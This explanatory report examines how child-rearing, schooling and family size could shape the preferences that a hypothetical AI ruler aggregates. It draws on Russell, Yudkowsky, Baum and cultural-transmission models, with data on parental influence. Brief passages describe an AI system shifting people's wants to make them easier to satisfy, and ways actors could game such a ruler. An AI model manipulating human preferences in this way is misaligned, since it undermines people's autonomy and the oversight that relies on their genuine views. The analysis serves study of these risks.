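# Control over child-rearing and education when an AI ruler aggregates citizens' preferences

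## An AI ruler that follows citizens' preferences, and where children come in

A preference-aggregating AI ruler is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that governs a society by finding out what its citizens want and combining their preferences to set policy. The risk researcher Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, writes that AI systems that combine many people's values are uncommon and used mainly for research. Writers on AI have discussed the idea since at least 2004 because it offers an answer to the question of whose values a machine powerful enough to govern should follow, and following everyone's looks fairer than following its programmers'.

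Children complicate that answer. A ruler of this kind acts on people's preferences, but nobody is born with political preferences. Parents, teachers, religious communities and governments all help form them. When a five-year-old becomes an adult in thirteen years, the ruler will count their policy preferences along with everyone else's, so whoever raised them may have gained something close to a second say. How much influence this gives depends a good deal on how the ruler works.

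### Russell's machine and Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, to rebuild AI on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

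Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers fix an objective and the machine pursues it regardless of everything they left out. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Human Compatible* (2019), he gives the example of a request for coffee. A machine built on the standard model makes the coffee its only goal and might cross a desert to get it. Russell's alternative is a machine that treats the request as one small clue to a much larger set of preferences. Other clues come from the rest of people's behaviour, which for Russell includes speech, silence, and everything people have ever written down or filmed. When unsure, the machine asks permission, and it lets people switch it off because it may be about to do something they would dislike.

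Russell wrote the three principles as a plan for safe machines in general, household robots included, and they become a scheme of government only if such a machine has authority over many people at once. He names two open problems that bear directly on that case. One is how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. The other is the "plasticity of human preferences". People's wants change, so the machine needs a way to act for a person who will want different things later, and designers have to make sure it has no incentive to alter people's wants to make them easier to satisfy. Russell's usual example is the social media feed, which he says has learned to push users towards extremes because people at the extremes click more predictably. In the danger he describes, the machine changes what people want, but parents and schools also shape people, and the three principles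 don't require a machine to consider how the preferences it serves came about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had earlier made a more ambitious proposal for an AI that acts on what people would want under better conditions than their present ones. In his simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision, but says his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

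In the full proposal, the AI would estimate what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky explains the last phrase as a warning against modelling people as if each made decisions alone in a padded cell. People develop by dealing with one another, so the AI also has to estimate those dealings, including the social forces that make people kinder. This report calls the result for one person that person's extrapolated preferences.

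"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people strongly agree, and leaves options open where humanity's course is still unpredictable. Strength and clarity of feeling count as well as numbers, and Yudkowsky wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. He also meant the procedure as a starting point that would work out what arrangement people would prefer and might then replace itself, so calling it a ruler stretches his proposal. But he expected its output to be one of the major forces shaping the future while it ran, which is enough to raise questions about upbringing.

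A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, presents the idea as unsuitable for anyone's first advanced AI and would extrapolate the wishes of all humans now alive. That includes very young children, although Yudkowsky had doubts about extrapolating an infant's wishes from the infant's mind alone. The article gives several reasons for including them: ignoring living people because they are powerless seems unfair, the children will live in the resulting future, their relatives might take offence, and "everyone alive" is an easy line to draw.

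The two models treat the effects of upbringing differently. Russell's machine would try to satisfy whatever preferences an adult has. Yudkowsky's would first estimate whether the adult would still hold them with better information and more time to think. A conviction based on a factual error learned in childhood might not last, but it is harder to predict whether loyalties and tastes would.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

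Both models treat humanity's preferences as a single total, but Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that many totals are possible, and that designers choose among them, knowingly or not, when they decide whose preferences count (standing), how to measure them, and how to combine them (aggregation).

Baum discusses standing, meaning whom the AI counts, and uses children as one example. Democracies exclude children from voting on the ground that they lack the capacity for reasoned judgement (the voting age in the United States is 18), yet about a quarter of the human population is under 15. Baum thinks leaving them out is arguably unfair and could skew the result, since young people differ from their elders on some questions, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people. He adds that the exclusion may not matter a great deal so long as parents have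 standing, because parents invest so much in their children's success. That argument is stronger for children's welfare than for their opinions, since a father may want his daughter to do well but also to keep beliefs she would drop if left to herself.

Measurement is how the AI finds out what each counted person wants. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. If a self-driving car learns from her behavior, it will speed. If it asks her how cars ought to drive, it will go slowly and save energy. There is some case for treating either result as her true view. Measuring young people's preferences is harder. If a fifteen-year-old attends worship every week because her parents insist on it, her attendance is at least as much evidence about them as about her.

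Aggregation is the rule that turns many people's preferences into one decision. Yudkowsky suggested that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%, whereas a simple head count would favor the 60%. Baum points out that weighing preferences by strength requires a way to compare strength between people, and that many people hold "protected" values, which they refuse to trade against anything else. Suppose one person believes that heavy pollution must be forbidden outright, and another that nobody may be denied the right to drive as they like. A machine that tries to measure the strength of these preferences could find that both are infinite. People often treat religious duties this way, so the problem is likely to arise wherever a ruler has to weigh them.

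Baum argues that designers cannot leave all this to the AI, because any process for deciding who counts needs a prior decision about who takes part in it. He compares this to women's suffrage. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

### Three ways to bend the outcome

After the designers have fixed the rules, other people can still influence the result. Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that moves society's combined values in the direction the actor prefers. The definition is deliberately broad and includes much honourable conduct, such as teaching ethics. Three kinds of action within it need to be distinguished.

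Voting theorists are most familiar with *misreporting one's own wants*. For example, a voter whose favourite has no chance backs the less bad of the two leading candidates. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that, under common conditions, no voting rule can remove the temptation to misreport.

Preference shaping means changing what other people want, by methods that range from honest argument through advertising and propaganda to forced assimilation. Baum notes that writers on AI had mostly treated people's values as fixed and so had given preference shaping little attention.

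*Changing who exists to be counted* can be done through killing or through population policy. Baum imagines one country building an AI that follows the values of everyone alive, and a rival country then killing the builders' entire population so that the AI follows the rival. As examples of population policy, Baum cites Israel's long-standing fertility policy, which aims in part to maintain a Jewish majority, and the forced sterilisation that many countries have used to limit the size of particular groups. If AI systems themselves had standing, their owners could increase the number counted by copying software.

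Child-rearing belongs under both of the last two headings. Having a child adds a person to the count, and raising the child influences that person's preferences. A couple who have four children and pass on their convictions have done both without lying to anyone, and most people would say they have done nothing wrong.

An AI that could read preferences accurately, whether from behaviour as Russell proposes or from the brain readout Yudkowsky contemplates, would end most misreporting, but it would not remove the influence of upbringing. A woman raised to want something really does want it, and a perfect instrument would record that. If anything, accurate measurement makes shaping preferences more attractive relative to lying, because lying would no longer work, while a change in what people sincerely want would still be recorded in full.

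A ruler could in principle accept some kinds of shaping and discount others, treating a good school differently from a re-education camp. Baum argues that the standard for telling them apart cannot come from citizens' combined values, since the shaping has already altered those values. Somebody has to supply the standard from outside those values, and much of the disagreement about children and an AI ruler is about who that should be.

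### The nearest real systems

The closest work, from 2025 and 2026, uses software that stands in for individual citizens. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, built "digital twins", language models tuned to predict what a particular person would choose. The data came from volunteers who picked between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The twins predicted unseen choices more accurately than the assumption that each voter backs everything in their side's programme.

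Low, Duys and colleagues (2026, *Habermolt*) opened a public website where AI agents interview their users, then write opinions and rank proposals while the users are away. By late May 2026 it had 159 agents and 140 deliberations. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic (an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649). Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is rough, but Low and colleagues think the agents may be expressing the underlying model's leanings instead of the user's.

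Other proposals have not been implemented. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, would give every citizen an AI delegate that votes on every law, and accepts the label "speculative". *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), a book excerpt in AI Frontiers, extends the idea to proxies that speak for children, animals and future generations in policymaking, though without giving them a vote. The excerpt also warns that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than already having them for an AI to find. For children, this raises a practical problem, because somebody would have to tell a six-year-old's proxy what the child wants, and the obvious candidates are the parents.

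### A day of rest

In a small invented society, an AI ruler controls one policy, a weekly day of rest, with a dial that runs from 0 to 100. At 100, shops, offices and public transport close for the whole day. At 40, they close for 40% of the day, a little under ten hours. At 0, the law treats the day like any other. Group A, which makes up 40% of adults, wants the dial at 100, and group B, the other 60%, wants it at 0. The ruler counts only adults, gives each the same weight, and knows what each wants.

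Under majority rule, the ruler adopts whole the policy that more than half of those counted favour. B has its majority, so the dial goes to 0. Under the averaging rule, the ruler sets policy at the average of what people want:

0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × 0 = 40

A does better under the averaging rule. Majority rule puts the outcome 100 points from what A wants, the furthest the dial allows, while averaging cuts the distance to 60. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2005) studies rules of this type and calls a minority protected when a change of rule brings the outcome closer to what its median member wants. It finds that averaging protects a minority if the minority carries enough weight, or if the majority's choice is bad enough for it.

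Renault and Trannoy observe in *Protecting Minorities through Voting Rules* that people tend to exaggerate their preferences when votes are averaged. A citizen who wants the dial at 60 and sees the average heading for 40 would do best to claim to want 100. In the invented society, nobody can gain by exaggerating, because the two groups already want opposite ends of the dial. Misreporting doesn't help under majority rule either, because there are only two positions to choose from. The dial can therefore move only if what people want changes or the number of people changes.

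A ruler that follows Yudkowsky's model might decline to set the dial because two large groups firmly disagree. Declining would favor B, because without a law the dial sits at 0, where B wants it.

The two rules also respond differently when a group grows. If A grew from 40% of adults to 45%, the averaging rule would move the dial by five points and majority rule would not move it. If A grew to 51%, averaging would set the dial at 51 and majority rule would move it from 0 to 100. If the adults on both sides have made up their minds, A can grow only through people who are not yet adults.

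## How raising children turns into influence over later decisions

How far group A can grow in the day-of-rest society depends on how values pass from adults to children. In *A model of cultural transmission, voting and political ideology*, Bisin and Verdier (2000) combined economists' standard model of that process with majority voting. In their version, what parents do today affects how their children will vote, and parents take the expected result of that vote into account when deciding what to do. Their examples were museums and swimming pools, but the model also applies to an AI ruler that adopts whatever most adults want, because such a ruler turns adults' preferences into policy by the same rule as majority voting.

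### From one generation to the next

Bisin and Verdier divide adults into two types, here called groups A and B, and write q for A's share. Every adult has one child. Children start without settled preferences and acquire them in two steps. With probability τ, the direct transmission rate, a child takes on the parent's values through the parent's effort. If that fails, the child copies a random adult from the parents' generation, who represents the teachers, neighbours and role models a child meets and belongs to A with probability q.

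The groups can have different rates, τa and τb. The chance of growing up to be an A is

τa + (1 − τa) × q for a child of A parents

(1 − τb) × q for a child of B parents

Suppose A has 40% of adults and a rate of 0.5, while B's parents make no effort and leave the matter to society at large. Then 70% of A's children join A (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), and so do 40% of B's. Weighted by the number of families, A's share of the next generation of adults is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52. Under majority rule, the dial jumps from 0 to 100, although no adult has changed his or her mind. Nearly half of the new majority (24 of the 52 percentage points) grew up in B's homes.

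For any starting share, with q′ as A's share of the next generation, the sum simplifies to

q′ = q + q(1 − q)(τa − τb)

Only the difference between the two rates affects A's share. If B's parents also reach 0.5, then 70% of A's children and 20% of B's join A, which leaves A at 40%, where it began. The two sides' efforts to gain influence cancel out. Parents who simply wanted children like themselves still benefit, since 70% of A's children take after them, compared with 40% if neither side had made the effort. But neither side can safely stop. If A's parents gave up while B's continued at 0.5, A would fall to 28%.

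### Why parents bother

Transmission takes parents' time and money, and limits where they can live and which schools they can use. Bisin and Verdier assume that this burden starts at zero and grows at an increasing rate as τ rises. Parents accept it because of what the two economists call "imperfect empathy". They care how their children's lives will go, but they judge those lives by their own preferences.

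Suppose a mother in A expects the law to close everything on the day of rest. Her daughter will enjoy the day if she grows up in A but merely put up with it if she grows up in B. In the second case, the mother will think her daughter is missing something good, whatever the daughter herself thinks. If the mother instead expects the dial to stand at 0, she expects no public day of rest for her daughter to enjoy in either group, so in this model she gains nothing by passing on the taste for one. In the basic version, parents in B hardly care which type their child becomes, because the law burdens a child of either type, so they make no effort and τb is zero.

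With a simple cost of ½τ², an A parent who expects the law chooses

τa = (1 − q) × v

where v is the value the parent puts on having a child who enjoys the day, discounted because it lies in the future. A parent who expects no law chooses zero. The factor (1 − q) is there because parents can relax as their values become more common: a child who doesn't learn them at home will probably pick them up elsewhere. If v is 5/6, A's parents at 40% choose exactly the rate of 0.5 used above.

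Parents can affect whether their own child will fit the coming policy, but a single family has no noticeable effect on the policy itself, so parents can't be raising children in order to win. In a society with a million children, a couple who raise their child's chance of joining A from 40% to 70% move the expected dial by 0.00003 points under the averaging rule. Under majority rule, they don't move it unless the groups are tied. *Epidemic dynamics with homophily, vaccination choices, and pseudoscience attitudes* (2020) adapts the same model to adults who try to change each other's minds about vaccines. It rules out a public motive for the same reason: no one person's persuasion measurably affects the spread of a disease, so a wish to avoid infection cannot explain why people try to persuade others.

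The "second say" that parents gain from a child is real when added up across a group, but it is too small to explain what any one couple does.

### Giving up and taking over

If parents work harder when they expect to be on the winning side, a minority's prospects depend partly on whether its members expect to win. By Bisin and Verdier's first proposition, this is true only if the minority is above a certain size, which is less than half the population. A smaller minority never tries. With v at 5/6 and the simple cost above, the threshold is about 38%. Parents in a group with 35% of adults would reach a rate of 0.54 if they expected to win, but that would raise the group's share only to 47%. They can work out that they still wouldn't get the law, so none of them makes the effort and the group stays at 35%.

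When A's share is between the threshold and one half, the outcome depends on what A's parents expect. At 40%, if they expect to lose, they do nothing and A loses. If they expect to win, they transmit at 0.5, which raises A's share to 52% and gives it the majority. B's passive parents then keep losing children to A, and in the long run everyone belongs to A.

Bisin and Verdier think this gives ideology a role. If enough people share a vision of the good society to come, it can coordinate parents around the expectation of winning. An ideology holding that the law should never pass would be equally self-fulfilling. The threshold is lower when a group stands to gain more. Raising v to 1 lowers it to about 35%, and cutting v to one half raises it to 43%.

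The assumption that B's parents do nothing is hard to believe for most real disputes, and Bisin and Verdier drop it in their third proposition. Each group now wants something of its own from government. B might want shops open all week, so its parents also have a reason to raise children who will enjoy the coming policy. The model now has two thresholds, one on each side of half the population. A group that starts below its own threshold dwindles to nothing, because only the majority's parents are working to pass on their preferences. Between the thresholds, either group can end up with the whole population.

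If B's parents care as much as A's, the thresholds in the example are about 38% and 62%, and the invented society falls between them. If everyone expects A to win, A's share rises from 40% to 52%. If everyone expects B to win, B's parents transmit at a rate of 0.33, A's parents make no effort, and A's share falls to 32%, too small for A to recover. The two outcomes differ only because people's expectations differ. An AI ruler that knew everyone's preferences and published a forecast of the next generation's would create those expectations, and within this range either forecast could prove correct.

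How much of this holds outside the model depends on whether parents want their children to fit the coming policy or to share the family's values whatever the policy. Many people who keep a weekly day of rest would teach their children to keep it under any law. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization* (Bisin and Verdier 2011), a survey of the field, describes a version in which parents want to pass on their values regardless of policy, and its results are very different. Parents' effort is again (1 − q) times the value they place on having a like-minded child, but that value no longer depends on which group is winning. Minorities then try hardest, because their children are less likely to pick up the family's values from the rest of society, and neither group disappears. A's share of the population settles at the value A's parents place on having a like-minded child, divided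 by the sum of that value and the corresponding value for B's parents. If A's parents care twice as much as B's, A ends up with two thirds of the population from almost any starting point.

Real communities probably contain both kinds of parent. The first version fits preferences that are worth little without public provision, such as a taste for opera or for state schooling in a minority language. The second seems more accurate for religious practice, and it gives little reason to expect a devout minority to give up because it cannot win a vote.

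### When somebody coordinates the families

Unlike a couple, a church, a party or a state can change the result, so gaining power can become a reason for it to raise children in a certain way. Bisin and Verdier's second proposition covers a group, A, whose collective institution sets everyone's effort. A child who joins A helps bring about the law that every other A family wants, and the institution takes this benefit into account while individual families do not. The group can therefore take over starting from a smaller share of the population than if its families acted separately.

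Parents in the 35% group would choose an effort of 0.54 on their own, leaving the group short of a majority. A church that got every family to 0.66 would carry the group just past one half, and with the costs and values used here the families would be better off for it. Coordination would remain worthwhile down to a starting share of about 29%. A smaller group cannot win in a single generation, however devoted its families are. In the best case for A, every child of A parents joins A and B's parents make no effort. A child then ends up in B only if it has a B parent and also copies a B adult, which happens with probability (1 − q)², where q is A's starting share. A wins if that probability is less than one half, so q must exceed 1 − √0.5, or 29.3%.

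The church has trouble enforcing this, though. It needs an effort of 0.66 from families who would each choose 0.54, and every couple would do better to let the others make the extra effort. Bisin and Verdier (2023) review later work in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* and describe Jean-Paul Carvalho's answer, in which organisations set a minimum level of participation and exclude those who fall below it. Groups whose values are further from the mainstream set stricter rules, which gives them an advantage in acting together.

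An organiser helps medium-sized groups most. A very small group cannot win even with one, and a group above the threshold for families acting on their own may need only the confidence to try. The 2023 review also reports a similar result by Verdier and Yves Zenou for a leader who plans far ahead and pays for things that make the group's values attractive.

Leaders do not always want what their followers want. The same review covers a model by Esther Hauk and Hannes Mueller with two kinds of leader, one who wants converts and one who lives off members' effort. Both gain by persuading followers that the other group's way of life is inferior. The leader who lives off members' effort can also gain by making the other group more hostile. Hostile outsiders raise their own children more carefully, so the leader's group shrinks and its frightened parents put in more effort.

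Iyigun, Rubin and Seror (2021) model elites who are losing ground economically and spend public money on things that only people who share their culture can use. Parents see that this culture will have support and pass it on to their children, and the elites' later political weight grows with the number of people who share it. *A Theory of Cultural Revivals* applies the model to the American South after Reconstruction, where white planters funded segregated schools and hospitals that tied poor whites to them along racial lines, and to Turkey, where the cleric Fethullah Gülen's movement built schools for decades from the 1960s on, before Islamists consolidated power. Two cases chosen to fit a theory can't show how often this happens, but they do show elites using schools to pursue a motive that no single parent has.

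### Majority rule compared with averaging

Bisin and Verdier's 2000 model assumes majority voting. They argue that their results would still hold if one group's votes counted for more, or if the outcome were partly random, provided that the gain from transmission rises with a group's share and that above some threshold share the group is likely to get its way. The averaging rule has no such threshold, so comparing it with majority voting means extending the model beyond what they proved, while keeping the same equation for how shares change.

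A technical choice that looks minor may determine which of the rules a ruler uses. Suppose a machine like Russell's sets the dial to minimise total dissatisfaction. If it assumes that dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the distance from what a person wants, it will put the dial wherever the majority wants it. If it assumes that dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, so that large misses are much worse than small ones, the best position is exactly the average. In Bisin and Verdier (2024), *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions*, the government maximises a weighted sum of this general kind. Within the culturally mixed part of society, each culture's weight is its share of the people, so policy can shift gradually as shares change.

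The table gives the result of one generation in which A transmits at 0.5 and B makes no effort.

| A's share of adults now | A's share in the next generation | Dial under the averaging rule | Dial under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | from 10 to 14.5 | stays at 0 |
| 20% | 28% | from 20 to 28 | stays at 0 |
| 30% | 40.5% | from 30 to 40.5 | stays at 0 |
| 40% | 52% | from 40 to 52 | from 0 to 100 |

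A group with 20% of adults gains eight points on the dial under averaging and nothing under majority rule. If it kept up the same rate, its share would rise from 28% to 38%, then to 49.9%, and finally to a 62% majority with the fourth generation of children. Under averaging, each generation would move the dial further toward the group's position. Under majority rule, the first three generations of parents would have no effect on the law, and the dial would move from one end to the other with the fourth.

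A family in a small group adds more to its group's share of adults than a family in a large one. In a society of 100 families, the 20 families of a 20% group together raise that share by eight percentage points, or 0.4 points per family. The 40 families of a 40% group raise theirs by twelve points, or 0.3 per family, because a larger share of their children would have joined A anyway. The total gain is still modest for a very small group. One with 5% of adults would grow to a little over 7%.

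The averaging rule also gives the majority a reason to keep increasing its share. Under majority rule, B already has the dial at 0 with 60% and needs only to stay above one half. Under averaging, B could move the dial from 40 to 28 by transmitting at 0.5 while A's parents did nothing. Renault and Trannoy's point that averaging can protect a minority holds for the preferences people have today, but averaging also leaves A's share of influence open to competition in every generation, whatever the size of the groups.

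This competition need not keep escalating. In the model of Iyigun and colleagues, the final division of public spending matches population shares exactly, which makes it the closest published parallel to the averaging rule. Parents again want children whose preferences fit the policy. Minority parents have more reason to make an effort, because their children are less likely to pick up those preferences from the rest of society, but the public good those children would enjoy is smaller. If both groups benefit equally from their own good and spending starts out proportional to their numbers, the two effects cancel. Both groups then pass on their preferences at the same rate, and their population shares stay constant. Each starting division of spending leads to only one outcome, so parents' beliefs alone cannot shift society toward either group. The elites still can if they care enough about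 the future, because they choose the starting division.

If an AI ruler averaged citizens' preferences, a group's influence would no longer jump when it became a majority, so small minorities would no longer have that reason to give up. But any organisation able to coordinate families would have a reason to do so, whatever its size.

Real majorities are less uniform than A and B, which weakens the contrast somewhat, since a group's growth beyond one half can matter under majority rule too. Bisin and Verdier also consider a version in which incomes differ and taxes pay for the public good. When the group that wants the good has only just reached a majority, its richer members side with the other group to keep taxes low. As the group grows, it no longer needs their votes, and provision rises.

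### Larger families

So far every adult has had one child. Without that assumption a group can also grow by having more children.

Suppose group A makes up 10% of adults and group B the rest, A has three times as many children per adult, and all children stay in their parents' group. A would have 30 children for every 90 born to B, making it 25% of the next generation. Its share would rise to 50% in the second generation and 75% in the third. If the AI averages citizens' preferences, its policy would shift toward A's preferences with each generation.

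Births by themselves do nothing, however. If s is the share of children born to A, and both groups transmit at the same rate τ, the model gives

q′ = q + τ(s − q)

When τ is 1, the 10% group grows to 25%. When τ is 0.5, it grows to 17.5%. When τ is 0, it stays at 10%, because all the children copy adults at random and nine in ten adults belong to B. Equal effort by the two groups cancelled out when families were the same size, but now it favours the group with more children.

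The Amish, a Christian community in North America that lives largely apart from modern society, come close to the first case. According to Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*, their families average about five children, and typically 85% or more of the young people join the church. Although the Amish do not seek converts, their church districts grew from 200 in 1951 to 3,115 in 2025. With 85% retention instead of 100%, and no losses from B, the invented 10% group would reach 21%, 38% and then 55% over three generations, passing one half about a generation later than with full retention.

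Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, grew from 10% of the country's population in 2009 to 14% in 2023, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2023*. The Jerusalem Post, covering a later edition of the report, wrote that 57% of Haredim are under 19. A ruler that counted only adults' preferences would for now give Haredim less weight than their share of the population, but the difference would shrink as those children grew up. Another study by the institute projects that almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox by 2050 (Tercatin, *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*).

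Projections like that depend on families staying large. Haredi families averaged about 7.3 children two decades ago and now average 6.2, according to All Israel News. It attributes the fall to housing pressure, living costs, more attention to women's well-being and the growing number of Haredi women with academic education. The three generations of compounding in the invented case are an upper limit on what usually happens.

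Parents also face a trade-off between having many children and bringing each one up carefully. Bisin and Verdier's 2011 survey treats family size as a choice. If transmission rates are fixed, parents in the majority have larger families because their children are more likely to turn out like them, and society moves towards uniformity. If parents also choose their effort, each extra child increases the effort transmission requires, which is enough to restore the result in which both groups survive. Parents in communities that share the work of upbringing may avoid some of this extra effort, which could help explain how the Amish combine large families with high retention.

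### More groups, adult converts and children who choose

The arithmetic is easy with two groups and a single question, but most societies have more of both. Bisin and Verdier's later surveys report that when parents value like-minded children regardless of policy, several groups that care equally about this will all survive and end up the same size. Groups that care much less than the others die out, and the more groups there are, the closer they have to be in how much they care for all of them to last.

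Moderate views can be especially vulnerable. The 2023 review describes work by Jiabin Wu and Hanzhe Zhang on a society with a left, a right and a centre. If parents at each extreme mind losing a child to the opposite extreme at least twice as much as losing one to the centre, they work harder than moderate parents to pass on their views, and the centre eventually vanishes. On the day-of-rest dial, a population that mostly wanted 50 could split into one half at 0 and the other at 100. A ruler that averaged preferences would keep the dial at 50 throughout, even after nobody wanted that setting.

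Bisin and Verdier also assume that a person's preferences never change after childhood. Adults do change their minds, and *Epidemic dynamics with homophily, vaccination choices, and pseudoscience attitudes* models this by having pairs of adults meet and one try to convert the other. Each conversion weakens the link between who raised a person and the preferences the ruler eventually records. A ruler that measured preferences continually would pick up these changes at once, so early influence would matter less than the one-generation calculations suggest wherever adults are open to persuasion. The calculations are more accurate for communities that keep their adult members away from outsiders.

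The children in the original model are passive, which may be its least realistic feature. In one extension, described in Bisin and Verdier's 2011 survey, parents and society pass on a minority identity, but the child decides how strongly to hold it. Young people surrounded by outsiders may identify less with their group because they want to fit in, or more because a strong identity makes daily contact with the majority easier to bear. In the second case, a state that mixed minority children with others to weaken their parents' influence could strengthen it instead. In another extension, by Francesco Giavazzi and colleagues, parents also care whether a value will be useful in the child's working life, so whether a minority assimilates depends partly on what its children would gain by leaving the group.

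Acemoglu and Robinson (2025), in *Culture, Institutions, and Social Equilibria*, treat culture as a set of elements that people combine in different ways as politics changes. A community might pass down its day of rest unchanged but change its view of the law, arguing at one time that the state should protect the day for everyone and at another that the state should stay out of duties to God. If this is right, parents and churches can succeed to some extent in passing on these elements and still have little influence over which policies their children will want from a ruler. The models of transmission would then overstate the influence that comes from raising children, especially on policies where the community's tradition can be read in more than one way.

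The size of that influence also depends on τ. The value 0.5 is only a convenient choice, and in 2000 Bisin and Verdier knew of no study that had directly tested how transmission works.

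## How strongly parents and schools shape adult political values

Later evidence suggests that 0.5 is too high for political opinions in most families and too low for a few closed religious communities. Researchers can estimate the transmission rate, τ, by comparing how often children of A parents and children of B parents join A. In the model, the gap between those two probabilities equals τ if both groups of parents transmit at the same rate. If 60% of religious parents' children grow up religious, compared with 40% of everyone else's, the gap is 20 percentage points and τ is 0.2. This works only if the parents' own efforts cause the whole gap, which they rarely do.

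### How much children resemble their parents

For *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (2026), Tamariz, Walker and colleagues surveyed 1,905 students at the University of Western Australia, and 4,000 of the students' parents, grandparents and friends, about religion, politics, health and leisure. They analysed the 582 students with answers from at least one parent and one friend, classing everyone as above or below average on each subject. Having religious parents raised a student's chance of being religious by 42 percentage points, holding the friends' religiosity constant. Having right-wing parents raised the chance of being right-wing by 19 points, slightly less than the 21 points for having right-wing friends. For music and reading, the parents' effect was 7 or 8 points.

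The remaining influence favored left-wing and secular views. By the same estimates, 46% of students whose parents and friends leaned right were on the left, while only 14% of students with left-leaning parents and friends were on the right. For religion, 30% of students from religious circles were not religious, and 10% of students from non-religious circles were. In Bisin and Verdier's model, a child who doesn't follow the parents copies a random adult. These students seem to have copied a source more left-wing and secular than their families and friends, possibly the university.

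These figures are rough, partly because the sample was students at one university, nearly three quarters of them women, and doesn't represent Australia as a whole. The fitted estimates also don't always match the raw counts. For environmentalism, the gap between the children of environmentalists and other students is 13 to 17 points in the raw counts, depending on the friends' views, but 22 in the fitted estimate. Sorting people into two groups also loses information. On the full scales, students' scores correlate with their parents' at 0.59 for religiosity and 0.31 for politics, very close to the 0.57 and 0.32 that Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues found among American students in 1982. In the two-group model, the parent-child correlation equals τ when the groups' shares are stable, so these correlations provide a second, higher set of estimates of τ.

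Political scientists have long regarded party loyalty as the political trait that American parents pass on most successfully. *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification* (Ojeda and Hatemi, 2015) used two surveys in which people reported their own party and what they believed their parents' party to be. The first, from 1988, covered 8,636 families. The second, from 2006 and 2008, covered 2,048 pairs of mothers and children, with younger children than the first. The paper counted a party as passed on only if the child knew the parent's party and shared it, which was true of about 46% of children in the first survey and 49% in the second. In the second survey, 18% knew their mother's party and rejected it, 20% adopted a party they wrongly believed to be hers, and 13% were wrong about her party and rejected the one they thought she supported.

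In the 1988 survey, 67% of children who were right about their mother's party adopted it, and 61% of those who were wrong adopted the party they thought was hers. Many children apparently want to follow their parents but don't know which party their parents support. A follow-up, *The role of child perception and motivation in political socialization* (2021), found that a more political home helps children recognise their parents' party but does not make them more willing to adopt it. Closeness to their parents makes children more willing to adopt the party but does not help them recognise it. Education does not affect whether children know their parents' party, but it makes them more likely to reject the party they believe their parents support.

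The 49% match rate overstates τ, because some children would match their mothers by chance. In the second survey, 42% of children were Democrats, 31% were Republicans and 27% were neither. If their mothers divided in the same way, about 35% of pairs would match without any transmission. Correcting for these chance matches gives a τ of about 0.22. It could be as high as 0.42 if all the children who were wrong about their mother's party, and rejected the party they thought she supported, happened to choose her real one.

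Even when a match between parent and child isn't luck, the parents may not have caused it. Ojeda and Hatemi imagine Republican parents with two Republican children, one who knows the parents' party and follows it, and one who thinks the parents are Democrats and is rebelling. A survey that compared only the parties would count both as successful transmission. Families also share genes, a town, a church and an income, any of which can push parent and child in the same direction. Influence sometimes runs from child to parent. Tamariz and colleagues cite research on daughters who got their parents to buy greener products and on adolescents who changed their parents' attitudes to immigrants.

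Some estimates also understate parents' influence. Parents choose the neighbourhood and often the school, and so affect which friends a child makes. An estimate that holds friends constant leaves out this part of their influence.

Ojeda and Hatemi also report a 2007 finding by Boehnke and colleagues that parents passed on their values more strongly when those values were far from their society's average, and weakly or not at all when they were close to it. This fits the model's claim that minorities try harder, which is expressed by the factor (1 − q) in the parents' choice of effort. The same pattern could also arise without extra effort, since a family's influence is hard to detect when the rest of society teaches the same values.

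### Separating upbringing from genes

Adoption studies can help separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes, because adoptive parents raise a child without passing on their genes. If adopted children resemble their adoptive parents, and the agency did not match them by background, upbringing is the likely cause. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues, 2021) covers 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were by then over 30. For most of the seven attitudes measured, it reports both genetic and non-genetic transmission from both parents. Parents' influence therefore lasts well into the years when an AI ruler would be counting their children's preferences.

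Religion runs in families more strongly than politics does, but religious parents aren't necessarily better at teaching their views. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* reports the largest genetic effects for religiousness and social liberalism, and the largest effects of the home environment parents provide for political orientation and egalitarianism. Genes probably account for much of the 42-point gap for religion among the Australian students, and may account for a smaller share of the smaller gap for politics.

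The biggest adoption study measured whether people vote, not what they believe. *Like parent, like child* (Oskarsson, Ahlskog and colleagues, 2022) used Swedish records of actual turnout for more than four million parent-child pairs. People whose parents had voted in earlier elections were 23 percentage points more likely to vote themselves. Among more than 10,000 adoptees with traceable biological and adoptive parents, upbringing explained about two thirds of the resemblance and factors before birth one third. If the same split applied to the full 23 points, τ for voting would be about 0.15.

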